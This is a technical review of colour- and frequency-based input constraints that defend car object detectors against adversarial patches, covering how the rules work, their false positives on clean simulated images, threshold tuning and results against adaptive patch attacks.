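A patch made of large, smooth, vividly coloured blobs can pass the frequency constraint because it has little fine detail. Feng and colleagues have two colour rules that may catch such a patch. The hue and saturation constraint (their "HSV constraint") is, as mentioned earlier, a rule against many vivid hues close together. The rare-colour constraint (their "colour anomaly constraint") replaces colours that rarely occur in the training images. Neither rule needs a depth map or assumes that patches are rectangular.

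### Hue, saturation and value

Image files usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), each from 0 to 255. The HSV description expresses the same colour as hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on a colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the level of the strongest channel. If $M$ is the largest of the three amounts and $m$ the smallest, then

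$$V=M,\qquad S=\frac{M-m}{M},\qquad H=\begin{cases}60^\circ\times\dfrac{G-B}{M-m} & \text{if red is largest}\\[2ex] 120^\circ+60^\circ\times\dfrac{B-R}{M-m} & \text{if green is largest}\\[2ex] 240^\circ+60^\circ\times\dfrac{R-G}{M-m} & \text{if blue is largest}\end{cases}$$

with 360° added to a negative hue. A leaf-green pixel of (70, 110, 40) has a value of 110, a saturation of 70/110 = 0.64 and a hue of 120° − 60° × 30/70 ≈ 94°.

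Hue is unstable in near-grey pixels because the formula divides by $M-m$, which is close to zero there. The greys (121, 118, 119) and (118, 121, 119) look identical, but their hues are 340° and 140°, almost opposite each other on the circle. The same three-level changes in red and green would move the hue of a vivid red pixel, (220, 40, 60), by less than one degree. Hue is undefined for an exact grey, and software conventionally records it as 0°.

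Saturation has a similar problem in very dark pixels, where the formula divides by a small $M$. A pixel of (2, 0, 1) looks black, but its saturation is 1, the maximum.

### Many vivid hues close together

The hue and saturation constraint has five steps.

1. Convert the image to HSV.
2. Divide the colour circle into 16 bins of 22.5° each.
3. Centre a 9×9 window on each pixel and count the bins that contain at least one of its 81 pixels.
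4. Calculate the mean saturation of the window.
5. If at least 11 bins are present and the mean saturation is at least 64, set the central pixel to black.

The paper does not give the scale for the saturation threshold. The following examples assume a scale of 0 to 255, on which 64 is a quarter of the maximum. OpenCV, the image library used for the frequency constraint, stores saturation on this scale in ordinary images.

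Three invented windows show why the rule needs both tests.

| Window | Hue bins present | Mean saturation | Central pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 5 | 142 | unchanged |
| Vivid patch | 13 | 180 | black |
| Grey gravel | 14 | 8 | unchanged |

The foliage window has 60 leaf pixels with a saturation of 160, spread over four hue bins from yellow-green to blue-green, and 21 brown twig pixels with a saturation of 90 in a fifth bin. Its mean saturation is (60 × 160 + 21 × 90) / 81 ≈ 142, well above the threshold, but five bins are too few for the rule to change the window. The patch window has 54 pixels with a saturation of 230 and 27 with a saturation of 80, which average 180. Its 13 bins also exceed the limit, so the rule changes it. In the gravel window, small random differences between the channels scatter the hues around the whole circle, so only the saturation test keeps the rule from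 changing it. When Feng and colleagues dropped that test, the rule changed about forty times as many natural pixels in the training images.

The rule can still go wrong where something vivid meets something grey, because the hues and the saturation may come from different pixels. Suppose a window contains 40 pixels of a red tail light with a saturation of 200 and 41 pixels of tarmac with a saturation of 8. If the tarmac's unstable hues fall into 12 bins, the window meets the hue condition. The mean saturation is (40 × 200 + 41 × 8) / 81 ≈ 103, so the central pixel turns black, although the window has only one vivid colour. Counting only the hues of saturated pixels would avoid this mistake and still detect the patch in the table. A minimum brightness would similarly protect dark, noisy areas, where both hue and saturation are unreliable. The published steps include neither safeguard. Few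 natural pixels broke the rule in the simulated images, but noise from a real camera, particularly at night, could cause more such mistakes.

The small window lets this rule work at a greater distance than the frequency constraint. With the 800-pixel-wide image and 90° field of view assumed earlier, a one-metre square is still nine pixels wide at about 44 metres, while the frequency constraint stops working beyond about 7 metres. An A4 sheet is nine pixels wide at about 9 metres. The usable range is probably shorter because each camera pixel blends neighbouring colours as the patch recedes, leaving fewer hues and lower saturation.

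### Colours that are rare in the training images

The rare-colour constraint is based on a histogram of every pixel in every training image. Feng and colleagues divide the colour space into 16×16×16 cubes, 4,096 in all. If the space is RGB, which the paper does not state, each cube spans 16 levels per channel. The constraint forbids every cube that holds at most one pixel per image on average, or about two pixels in a million. This leaves 1,362 cubes, so about two-thirds of the colour cubes available to an unrestricted patch are very rare or absent in driving images.

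For each pixel in a new image, such as a magenta one of (250, 20, 235), the software finds the cube it belongs to and, if the colour is forbidden, changes it to the nearest permitted one.

- **Binning.** Dividing each amount by 16 and dropping the remainder gives cube (15, 1, 14).
- **Lookup.** Suppose this cube held 0.02 pixels per training image. That is below the limit of 1, so the colour is forbidden.
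- **Replacement.** Suppose the two closest permitted cubes are (11, 3, 10), a duller magenta, and (15, 8, 13), a pink. The nearest colours inside them are (191, 48, 175) and (250, 128, 223). Their straight-line distances from the original are $\sqrt{59^2+28^2+60^2}\approx 89$ and $\sqrt{0^2+108^2+12^2}\approx 109$, so the pixel becomes (191, 48, 175).

The pixel's hue changes only slightly, from 304° to 307°, while its saturation drops from 0.92 to 0.75. The paper does not define "nearest". Straight-line distance in RGB is the simplest choice, but it does not match human colour vision well, and nobody has shown that it matches what a detector responds to.

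The average count favours colours that cover large areas. One photograph with 10,000 pixels of a particular yellow would be enough to permit that yellow across a training set of 4,727 images. A green that appears only in distant traffic lights, at a dozen pixels per image, would have to occur in nearly 400 images to be permitted. Counting the images that contain a colour, as well as its pixels, would reduce this bias against small objects.

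Under the limit, each of the 2,734 forbidden cubes holds at most one pixel per training image on average, so the rule can change at most 2,734 pixels, or 0.6%, of the average training image. This maximum does not apply to new images, and the rule changed about 4,800 natural pixels in the average test image.

### Overlap between the colour rules

A typical patch breaks both constraints because both respond to vivid colours. But the hue and saturation constraint depends on a pixel's neighbourhood, while the rare-colour constraint depends only on the pixel itself. A plain magenta board satisfies the hue and saturation constraint because it contains one hue, but every pixel on it may be a forbidden colour. A dense mosaic of common colours, such as traffic-light red, road-sign yellow, grass green and sky blue, satisfies the rare-colour constraint but can break the hue and saturation constraint,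 because together the colours may fill 11 hue bins. Only the rare-colour constraint depends on brightness, so it can permit a dark red and forbid a bright red of the same hue and saturation. A patch in ordinary shades of grey satisfies both constraints.

The pixel counts suggest that the three constraints change many of the same pixels. When each was applied separately to patched test images, the frequency constraint changed about 6,700 patch pixels per image, the hue and saturation constraint 5,900 and the rare-colour constraint 2,800. All three together changed 7,600, about half the sum of the separate counts.

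Against patches computed without regard to the defence, adding the hue and saturation constraint to the frequency constraint raised mAP from 33.67% to 44.33%, close to the clean score of 44.67%. Adding the rare-colour constraint as well left mAP at 44.33%, so any benefit from it must come mainly against patches that evade the other two constraints.

### Black or the nearest colour

Blacking out a patch works well when the patch is on a blank wall. But if it covers part of a pedestrian, that part stays hidden, and the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from the rest.

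*AntiStyler* (2026) describes another masking defence, which masks image regions whose texture resembles random noise. It was tested on everyday photographs with patches placed on objects, each patch 30% to 50% as wide as the shorter side of the object's box. Against three attacks on Faster R-CNN, masking recovered between 45% and 67% of the mAP lost to the patches. The remaining loss includes the effects of patches that the method missed and of objects that stayed partly covered, but the results do not separate the two.

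Replacing a forbidden colour with the nearest permitted one preserves more of the scene than blacking it out. If a rule flags a distant green traffic light by mistake, blacking it out could erase the lit lens, while the nearest permitted colour will probably still be a green. However, replacement could shift an amber light towards red, and it can remove detail if several neighbouring colours are replaced with the same permitted one.

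The drawback is that a patch keeps its layout too, in slightly different colours. Whether it still works depends on how much the attack relies on exact colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested this with patterns optimised for a fixed palette. Swapping the palette for another removed the adversarial effect of all the patterns, which then performed about as well as the reference patches. This is encouraging for colour replacement, but the experiment changed the whole palette. Moving colours to the nearest permitted ones is usually a much smaller change and leaves permitted colours alone. An attacker can also choose permitted colours from the start.

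The evidence on masking natural content by mistake is mixed. *AntiStyler* reports that its method leaves most clean images unchanged and that the content it masks by mistake is mainly vegetation and vibrant fabrics. The hue and saturation constraint could plausibly mask bright fabrics too. For DETR, a different detector, these mistakes slightly improved the score on one set of clean images, from 52.8% to 53.0%, and the masks were often far from the detections that improved. Jing, Wang and colleagues argue in *False Positives Matter* that existing defences of this kind overlook false positives, which severely reduce the usability of the image. An average over many photographs can hide a mistake that matters on a road, such as blacking out a pedestrian in a brightly patterned coat.

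The repairs in the 2022 paper make sense given this. On the test images, the two rules that black out pixels changed few natural pixels, while the rule that changed thousands used the gentler repair, which moves each colour to the nearest permitted value. A single rule could also use both repairs, moving colours in doubtful cases and blacking out a region only when the evidence is strong.

### The order of the rules

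Feng and colleagues apply the frequency constraint first, then the hue and saturation constraint, and finally the rare-colour constraint. They report results only for this order. The order can matter because each constraint works on an image that the previous ones have already altered.

Black pixels have zero saturation, so a black rectangle lowers the mean saturation of every window that overlaps it. Suppose the frequency constraint blacks out most of a vivid patch but leaves a strip three pixels wide beside a grey road. A window centred on the strip now contains 27 patch pixels with a mean saturation of 180, 27 black pixels and 27 road pixels with a saturation of 8. The window's mean is about 63, just below the threshold, so the strip remains. In the original image, the same window would have contained 54 patch pixels and had a mean of about 123, so its central pixel could have turned black.

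Applying the hue and saturation constraint first would avoid this problem, but it might black out most of a patch and leave scattered coloured pixels. These would form fine, high-contrast detail against the black. Depending on how many pixels remained and how far apart they were, the frequency constraint might remove the whole area or flag nothing because no region was large enough.

A better reason to run the rare-colour constraint last is that it often makes colours duller, as in the magenta example, and can merge neighbouring hues. If it ran earlier, a patch might drop below 11 hue bins or a mean saturation of 64 and so escape the more destructive repair. Running it last also guarantees that the finished image contains only permitted colours, though the image may no longer satisfy the other two constraints. The permitted colours almost certainly include the black left by the earlier repairs,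 because shadows and tyres make black common. Using all three constraints to flag pixels in the original image before making any repairs would remove most of the dependence on order.

### Colour in more recent defences

Patch-removal methods that train a model can learn colour differences without hand-written rules. *PatchZero* (2023), for example, starts from the observation that patches often have quite different colour and texture distributions from natural images. Two defences from 2026 calculate statistics directly, as the 2022 constraints do, but use colour less explicitly.

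Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, use mutual information, which measures how much one set of values reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often the values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs overall. If the two sets are unrelated, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y)$ and the result is zero. PatchBlock divides the image into chunks with a moving 50-pixel window and calculates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data, then picks out the chunks that need the fewest splits to separate from the rest. The paper's introduction describes the statistic as a dependence across colour channels, but the method section defines it over pixel intensities, so it is unclear what role colour plays.

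PatchBlock's repair lies between blacking out and changing individual colours. It breaks each unusual chunk down into simple patterns and keeps only the strongest, enough to retain 85% to 90% of the original information. The algorithm selects a fixed share of the chunks in every image, so it also alters images that contain no patch, whereas an absolute threshold, such as 11 hue bins, can leave a clean image untouched.

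On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 79.45% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.65%. For person detection on the INRIA photographs, PatchBlock raised the reported score under attack from 14.28% to 92.86%. These percentages match 2 and 13 correct results out of 14, which suggests a very small test, though the paper does not give its size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim little loss on clean images, but their tables have no separate score for clean images after processing. They did not test an attack designed to evade PatchBlock.

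Processing time would be a problem in a car. In the detection test, PatchBlock took 0.33 seconds per image on a laptop, 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin embedded computer and 1.38 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. A car at 60 km/h travels about 23 metres in 1.38 seconds, more than the 20-metre braking distance cited earlier.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, treat variations in colour distribution as one sign of a patch. They warn that several existing defences fail when a patch shares the background's colours or texture, partly because statistics over a whole image dilute a local anomaly. Their method, APEX, therefore starts with regions where the detector's confidence in an object passes a threshold of 0.1 or lower, instead of the usual 0.5. Within each region, it combines mutual information, local variety of pixel values and abrupt edges into a map of suspicious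 areas. A segmentation model then finds the exact outline of the patch.

APEX repairs the image by inpainting, using a trained model to fill the gap with plausible scenery. This can look much more natural than a blacked-out area and may cause fewer false detections. But a mistake could do more harm, because if the method replaced a real pedestrian with road, nothing in the repaired image would show the detector or a person checking it that something was missing.

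## Setting thresholds and measuring the cost on clean images

A constraint's thresholds largely determine how often it damages ordinary scenery. Feng and colleagues chose theirs from data and report that the three rules together did not lower the detector's mAP on clean images. Their other scores fell slightly, and all of their evidence comes from one simulator.

### The simulated images

The experiments used CARLA images from Armory, 4,727 for training and 165 for validation, each with a depth map. The validation images are labelled as the test set in the paper's tables. According to Armory, the object classes for this task are vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Stop signs are not included, so the experiments don't show whether the constraints make a detector miss them.

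The detector was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, a 50-layer network that extracts the image features used by the rest of the detector. Feng and colleagues took its weights from Armory and did not retrain it on repaired images, so its training data probably included no streets with black rectangles in them.

Each of the 165 images contains a plain green panel, or green-screen, standing in the simulated street. During an attack, software replaces the green with the patch and uses stored lighting data to make the patch look printed. The panel also marks which pixels belong to the patch, so natural and patch pixels can be counted separately. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists CARLA detection images in two sizes, 800×600 and 1280×960, and the percentages in the 2022 paper match the smaller size.

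### Choosing a threshold

Stricter thresholds alter more of the patch and more of the scene. If $\theta$ stands for a rule's thresholds, $P(\theta)$ for the patch pixels it alters and $N(\theta)$ for the natural pixels it alters, a sensible way to choose is

$$\max_{\theta}\ P(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(\theta)\le B$$

where $B$ is the most damage to clean images that the designer will accept. Suppose that lowering the hue limit from 11 bins to 9 raised the altered patch pixels from 5,900 to 6,300, but raised the altered natural pixels from 33 to 400. With a budget of 100 natural pixels, the limit stays at 11.

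Feng and colleagues give no such budget. They also do not show how the results change at other thresholds, or say which images they used to choose theirs. If they used the 165 test images, the reported drop in performance on clean images is optimistic, because the thresholds would be fitted to those images.

The paper reports one comparison, for the hue and saturation rule. Dropping the saturation condition, which amounts to setting its threshold to zero, raises the number of altered natural pixels per training image from 33 to 1,320. The paper doesn't report how many patch pixels the condition leaves unaltered. The number is probably small for ordinary patches, which are vivid, but without it we can't weigh the benefit to clean images against the loss of protection.

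The frequency rule's minimum area of 3,000 pixels suits the patches in the test images but would miss smaller ones. The three rules together altered 7,579 patch pixels per test image, so the average patch covered at least 1.6% of the image, and the minimum excluded few patches of that size. But Armory also lists a CARLA test set of 30 images with smaller patches. Those in its "small" group cover at most 0.5% of the image, or 2,400 pixels at 800×600, so the frequency rule would ignore all of them.

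### Natural and patch pixels altered

The counts below are averages per image, with each rule applied alone except in the last row. The final column is the ratio of patch pixels to natural pixels altered in the test set.

| Rule | Natural, training | Natural, test | Patch, test | Patch pixels per natural pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 431 | 46 | 6,678 | 144 |
| Hue and saturation | 33 | 8 | 5,874 | 715 |
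| Rare colour | 286 | 4,798 | 2,813 | 0.6 |
| All three | 748 | 4,853 | 7,579 | 1.6 |

The paper's text does not quite agree with its table. The text puts the frequency rule and the hue and saturation rule at fewer than 50 natural pixels per image in the training set, but the table gives 431 for the frequency rule. In the table, both rules are below 50 only on the test set. Elsewhere the text puts both rules at fewer than a couple of dozen natural pixels, which is true only of the hue and saturation rule on test images.

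The three rules make almost entirely separate mistakes on natural images. Their individual training counts add up to 749, and the combined count is 748. The rules overlap heavily on patches, as noted in the previous section. A new rule therefore tends to add all of its mistakes on clean images but only part of its benefit against patches, at least when the patches aren't designed to evade it.

The rare-colour rule stands out because it altered about 17 times as many natural pixels per image in the test set as in the training set, and more natural pixels than patch pixels. But natural pixels vastly outnumber patch pixels, and the rule altered about 1% of them, compared with up to 37% of the patch pixels. It therefore still singles out patches to some degree.

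We can learn little from the low training count, because the rule forbids only colours that are rare in those same images. The test scenes may contain colours that the training scenes lack, such as a car in an unusual paint or light at a different time of day. Alternatively, the count may have included the green-screen panel, whose bright green could account for most of the 4,798 pixels. The rule would then affect far fewer pixels of scenery. Feng and colleagues do not discuss either explanation. Repeating the count without the panel would distinguish between the two.

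### The claim of no loss

Feng and colleagues ran the detector on the clean test images with one, two and all three rules active.

| Active rules | mAP | True positive rate | Disappearance rate | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.67% | 52.74% | 43.72% | 0.81 |
| Frequency | 44.67% | 52.01% | 44.32% | 0.81 |
| Frequency, hue and saturation | 44.67% | 52.05% | 44.35% | 0.81 |
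| All three | 44.67% | 52.06% | 44.33% | 0.79 |

With all three rules, the true positive rate falls by 0.68 points and the disappearance rate rises by 0.61 points. The detector loses a net total of a little over 1% of the objects it had found and labelled correctly. The actual loss is larger if the repairs also helped it find some new objects.

The unchanged mAP is weaker evidence than it appears. Every mAP in the paper is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, which is the pattern that would result from rounding the scores of the three classes to whole percentages before averaging them. If so, each class could have lost almost a full point without changing the reported mAP, or a gain in one class could have cancelled a loss in another. The paper does not give scores by class, so readers cannot tell whether detection of traffic lights got worse while detection of vehicles improved.

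Even an exact mAP can hide missed objects if a filter also removes false detections, as JPEG compression did in the results described earlier. In Armory's tests with an overhead camera, JPEG lowered mAP on clean images by 6 points but lowered the true positive rate by 14 points. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* makes a similar criticism of using mAP to evaluate attacks. In some of its comparisons, the attack that lowered mAP more had a lower success rate by the paper's own measure.

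The frequency rule accounts for the whole loss in the true positive rate. Adding the rare-colour rule does not lower the rate further, even though it alters a hundred times as many natural pixels in the test set. This fits the way each rule repairs the image, since the frequency rule's black rectangles can hide an object, while the slightly duller colours left by the rare-colour rule rarely do. The number of natural pixels altered is therefore a poor guide to the number of detections lost.

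The frequency rule's average is especially misleading because the rule either leaves an image alone or removes at least 3,000 pixels. In the training set, an average of 431 pixels means the rule removed pixels from at most one image in seven. In the test set, an average of 46 pixels over 165 images allows at most two removals. Two typical images hold too few objects to explain the measured loss, even if the detector missed everything in both. Feng and colleagues may have counted natural pixels on patched images, where the rule would have used its single removal on the patch. Until someone repeats the count, the training figure is the safer estimate of what the rule does to clean images.

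The loss is still much smaller than that from JPEG compression. Armory's results from January 2022 cover the same simulator and the same type of detector, on three sets of ten images. JPEG lowered mAP on clean images from 0.43 to 0.40, 0.48 to 0.37 and 0.38 to 0.31, an average loss of 7 points. The true positive rate fell by 8 points on average, compared with 0.7 for the three constraints. With only thirty images the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. JPEG also harms tracking, where software follows each object from frame to frame. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, it lowered the detection accuracy score on 20 clean videos from 0.49 to 0.34.

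The 2022 test could easily have understated how much the constraints harm detection on clean images. The undefended detector found and correctly labelled only 53% of the labelled objects, and a filter cannot make a detector lose an object it had already missed. Small and distant objects are the easiest for a detector to miss and for a bad repair to erase. Repeating the clean test on Armory's later street-level sets would be more sensitive, because the undefended detector found and correctly labelled 75% to 82% of the objects there.

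### What the simulated images leave out

Even within the simulator, a change of resolution can cause errors. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied the defence to one low-resolution and one high-resolution CARLA image, each with a patch. All three rules located the patch in the low-resolution image. In the high-resolution image, the frequency rule marked the wrong place, and the rare-colour rule found the patch but also flagged a lot of natural content. The paper gives no pixel counts, and two images are too few to show how often such errors occur.

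Thresholds expressed in pixels would explain part of the problem. An image of 1280×960 has 2.56 times as many pixels as one of 800×600, so a hedge that covered 1,200 pixels now covers 3,072 and exceeds the area threshold of 3,000. To be equivalent at the larger size, the threshold would have to rise to 7,680 and the median filter would have to widen from 17 pixels to about 27. Even then the rule might behave differently, because the larger image contains fine texture that is blurred in the smaller one.

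Liu and colleagues list the sun's position and colour, fog, cloud, rain and the time of day among the settings of the CARLA simulator, and point out that a simulation can change one of them while holding everything else fixed. In *CART*, Sharma, Narayan and colleagues provide 4,500 CARLA images that include noon, sunset, night and rain, with stop signs and motorbikes among the labelled classes. Feng and colleagues do not describe the weather or light in their images, so it is unclear how much of this range their clean results cover.

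A simulator is much less able to supply the variety of things that people paint, print and wear. Vehicle advertising is an obvious problem for the frequency rule. A detailed photograph on the back doors of a lorry is flat, rectangular and free of depth edges, like a patch. With the 800-pixel-wide image and 90° field of view assumed earlier, the back of a lorry 2.5 metres wide and 2.7 metres high covers 3,000 pixels at about 19 metres. If the photograph had enough fine detail, the rule could black out the back of the vehicle directly ahead at any shorter distance, until the car came so close that the detail looked coarse. The detector might still recognise the lorry from its wheels and outline, but nobody has tested this.

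High-visibility clothing is more of a problem for the rare-colour rule. A fluorescent yellow jacket has few hues, so the hue and saturation rule leaves it unchanged. But if the simulated pedestrians never wear one, the rare-colour rule may forbid its colour, and the repair would replace it with a duller one, making a road worker stand out less. Fluorescent signs and emergency-vehicle markings carry the same risk. The hue and saturation rule could wrongly flag shop lights reflected in a wet road at night, because they can bring many vivid hues close together.

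Cameras differ too. Most colour cameras measure only one of red, green and blue at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which can create false colours along fine edges. They also adjust the balance between the channels to suit the light. If that adjustment raises blue by 8%, a blue value of 200 becomes 216 and moves into the next of the rare-colour rule's 16 bands. A permitted colour can then become forbidden without any change in the scene. The colour histogram is therefore valid only for one camera and its settings, and a carmaker that changes either should rebuild it.

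Researchers who train detectors on CARLA images try to overcome the difference between those images and real photographs. In *CARLA Simulated Data for Rare Road Object Detection*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for fire hydrants and crosswalks, varying the weather, road users and maps so that the detectors would work on real images. Adding simulated examples improved the results when real ones were scarce. Varying the simulations might also help with constraints, since a histogram built from them would permit more colours, but the attacker could use those extra colours too.

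### Evidence from other filters and from photographs

Nobody appears to have published a clean-image test of the three 2022 rules on real driving data. Work on other defences gives some idea of what to expect.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared five transforms of the whole image: JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction, random noise, a median filter and denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one. The attack used a patch that stays harmless until sound waves disturb the camera's image stabilisation and blur the picture. Zhu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the first four transforms and measured the attack's success and the detector's mAP on unattacked images. Strong settings stopped some attacks but also lowered clean mAP by an amount that the researchers thought might be unacceptable in a self-driving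 car.

The autoencoders had no strength setting. They had been trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (very small photographs), which are a poor match for the images they had to clean, and this may explain part of the drop in detection performance on clean images. A milder version of the same mismatch arises when the rare-colour rule is applied to a new set of driving scenes.

The closest recent figures from real photographs are for traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels. The paper trains two sign classifiers on masked images and reports that the defence lowers their clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Classifying a sign that fills the picture is much easier than finding a distant one in a street,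 so a detector could lose more accuracy.

The same paper found that classifiers with ordinary training often mislabelled masked images. This is directly relevant to the 2022 rules, two of which black out pixels before the image reaches a detector that had no special training. Training the detector on images with random black rectangles might reduce the harm from mistaken repairs, but it would give up one advantage of the method, that it works with an existing detector.

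### Setting thresholds on held-out images

A carmaker using these constraints would have to set the thresholds again on its own data. The following procedure would avoid most of the problems described above.

1. Divide the recordings into three groups, for building the rules, tuning the thresholds and final testing. Keep each journey in a single group. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and splitting them between groups would make the test far too easy.
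2. Build the colour histogram from the first group only. Include night, rain and every camera setting that the car will use.
3. Run the detector on the second group with and without the constraints, and list every object that it finds only without them. A paired list like this shows losses that gains elsewhere would cancel in an average.
4. Set a limit on lost objects before looking at patch results, with a separate limit for each class and distance range. Then choose the thresholds that remove the most patch content within those limits.
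5. Run the chosen thresholds once on the third group. If the result is disappointing and the thresholds change, the next test needs new images.

For the third step, certain objects deserve a separate check because a particular rule is likely to damage them.

| Object | Rule to watch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distant traffic lights | Rare colour | few pixels, so their colours barely register in the histogram |
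| Stop signs | Rare colour | vivid red, and absent from the 2022 detector's classes |
| Pedestrians in patterned clothes | Hue and saturation | many vivid hues close together |
| Road workers and emergency vehicles | Rare colour | fluorescent colours that ordinary scenes lack |
| Buses and lorries with advertising | Frequency | large, flat, detailed rectangles |

Public data can cover part of this list. According to Dataset Ninja, the Argoverse-HD driving dataset has 66,953 images with labels for cars, trucks, buses, people, bicycles, motorcycles, traffic lights and stop signs. The older KITTI dataset has 7,481 training images with labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but Dataset Ninja lists no classes for traffic lights or stop signs. Neither dataset labels road workers separately from other people, so someone would have to pick out images of them by hand. The frequency rule also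 needs a depth map for every image, ideally from the kind of sensor the car will carry.

The number of test images limits how rare a mistake the test can rule out. If a serious mistake occurs in a fraction $p$ of images, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a defence made no serious mistakes on 165 images, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images without a serious mistake, and more if they come from video, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

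Testing can continue after the car is on the road. The software can count the pixels that each rule alters in every frame, which requires no labels. A lasting rise in this count across many cars, like the jump from 286 to 4,798 in the 2022 results, would suggest that the scenes or cameras no longer match the images used to set the thresholds.

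## Testing against patches designed to satisfy the constraints

Most of the patches in the 2022 results described so far came from attackers who did not account for the constraints. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, such as a patch made to avoid fine detail and vivid colours.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

The case for adaptive testing rests largely on two re-examinations of published defences. Both deal mainly with image classifiers and small changes to the image, but their reasoning applies equally to patches. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. They broke six completely and one partly.

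All seven had a weakness that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which also affects how to test input constraints. A defence with this weakness disrupts the attacker's calculation of how each pixel affects the error, without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose the hue and saturation rule has turned a pixel black. A tiny change to the original pixel will almost never bring its window back within the limits, so the pixel stays black and its calculated effect is zero. The attacker's software then has no information about how to change the pixel, and the search stalls. The defence looks strong, even if some patch that satisfies the rule would easily fool the detector.

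One of the broken defences was a set of whole-image filters, including JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction. The strongest filters originally had a reported accuracy above 60% under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 0%.

Two others, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, are closer to the idea behind the 2022 constraints, because they replace each image with a similar one that fits a trained model of natural images. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. For Defense-GAN, the researchers found that the trained model can generate misleading images. A perfect repair would leave these images unchanged, but the actual repair was imperfect, which limited the practical attack to a 45% success rate. Harmful images can also satisfy hand-made rules and so get past them.

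Researchers then began to run adaptive tests much more often, but many of the tests were poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) say that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences and got around all of them, including a frequency-based method that used a sparse Fourier transform. The original tests had often reused attacks built for older defences. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, and that results against older attacks are only a sanity check.

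A roadside defence should meet this standard because it would be risky to rely on attackers not knowing the rules. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a secret a defence depends on should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A constraint's thresholds fail the second requirement, because anyone with a copy of the software could find them by trying images on it. Carlini and colleagues do concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to confuse self-driving cars. A vandal might well print a patch from the internet instead of computing one around a carmaker's thresholds, and tests with unmodified patches are a fair guide to that threat.

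Adaptive tests are also useful when there is no attacker. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that happens once in a billion cases. A deliberate search for failures is much more likely to find it.

The broadest recent evidence on patch defences comes from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, whose main tests used patches that hide people. Against ordinary patches, local gradients smoothing raised average precision from 30.7% to 71.6%, averaged over eleven detectors. Jedi, a defence that looks for regions with unusually high entropy (roughly, unpredictable pixel values), reached only 58.9%. Yet a patch optimised to be smoother easily bypasses local gradients smoothing, while adaptive attacks on Jedi achieve little. Zheng and colleagues explain that making a patch more predictable also makes it less harmful, whereas smoothing it does not weaken the attack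 much. The frequency constraint resembles local gradients smoothing more than it resembles Jedi, which suggests that it may also be easy to bypass.

The benchmark also rates *PAD* and DIFFender, a defence based on a random image-generating process, as relatively robust. They score well partly because complexity or randomness makes the attacker's calculation difficult. Given the 2018 findings, this result is much weaker evidence of security, because a better attack may get around the difficulty.

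### The attacks on the three constraints

Feng and colleagues tested their constraints with three versions of an existing attack called Robust DPatch.

- **An unmodified patch** leaves all the assumptions behind the constraints in place.
- **A greyscale patch broken into parts** removes the assumptions that patches are colourful and that their fine detail forms one large block.
- **A patch held within the permitted colours**, also in parts, removes the assumption that patches need vivid or rare colours.

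The following results are for the same detector and the same 165 simulated images as the clean tests.

| Constraints | Patch | mAP | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.67% | 0.81 |
| None | Unmodified | 19.33% | 7.2 |
| All three | None | 44.67% | 0.79 |
| All three | Unmodified | 44.33% | 0.89 |
| All three | Greyscale, in parts | 38.00% | 3.3 |
| All three | Permitted colours | 43.33% | 1.3 |

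The constraints almost completely neutralise the unmodified patch. Of the patches tried against them, the greyscale patch does the most damage. Without constraints, the unmodified patch lowers the detector's mAP by 25.3 points. With constraints, mAP under the greyscale patch is 18.7 points higher than the undefended detector's score under attack, so the constraints recover about 74% of the loss.

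The recovery in hallucinations is smaller, at about 61%. The detector still reports 3.3 phantom objects per image, four times as many as on clean images. This number matters more than mAP if a single phantom object in the lane is enough to make the car brake.

Feng and colleagues credit the greyscale attack to Mike Tan and the evaluation team of GARD, a US defence research programme on protecting AI from deception. Without that attack, the defended detector's lowest score in the table would have been 43.33%, and the constraints would have seemed to recover about 95% of the loss. This is only one case, but it is a good argument for having outsiders design the attack. Such checks are uncommon. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

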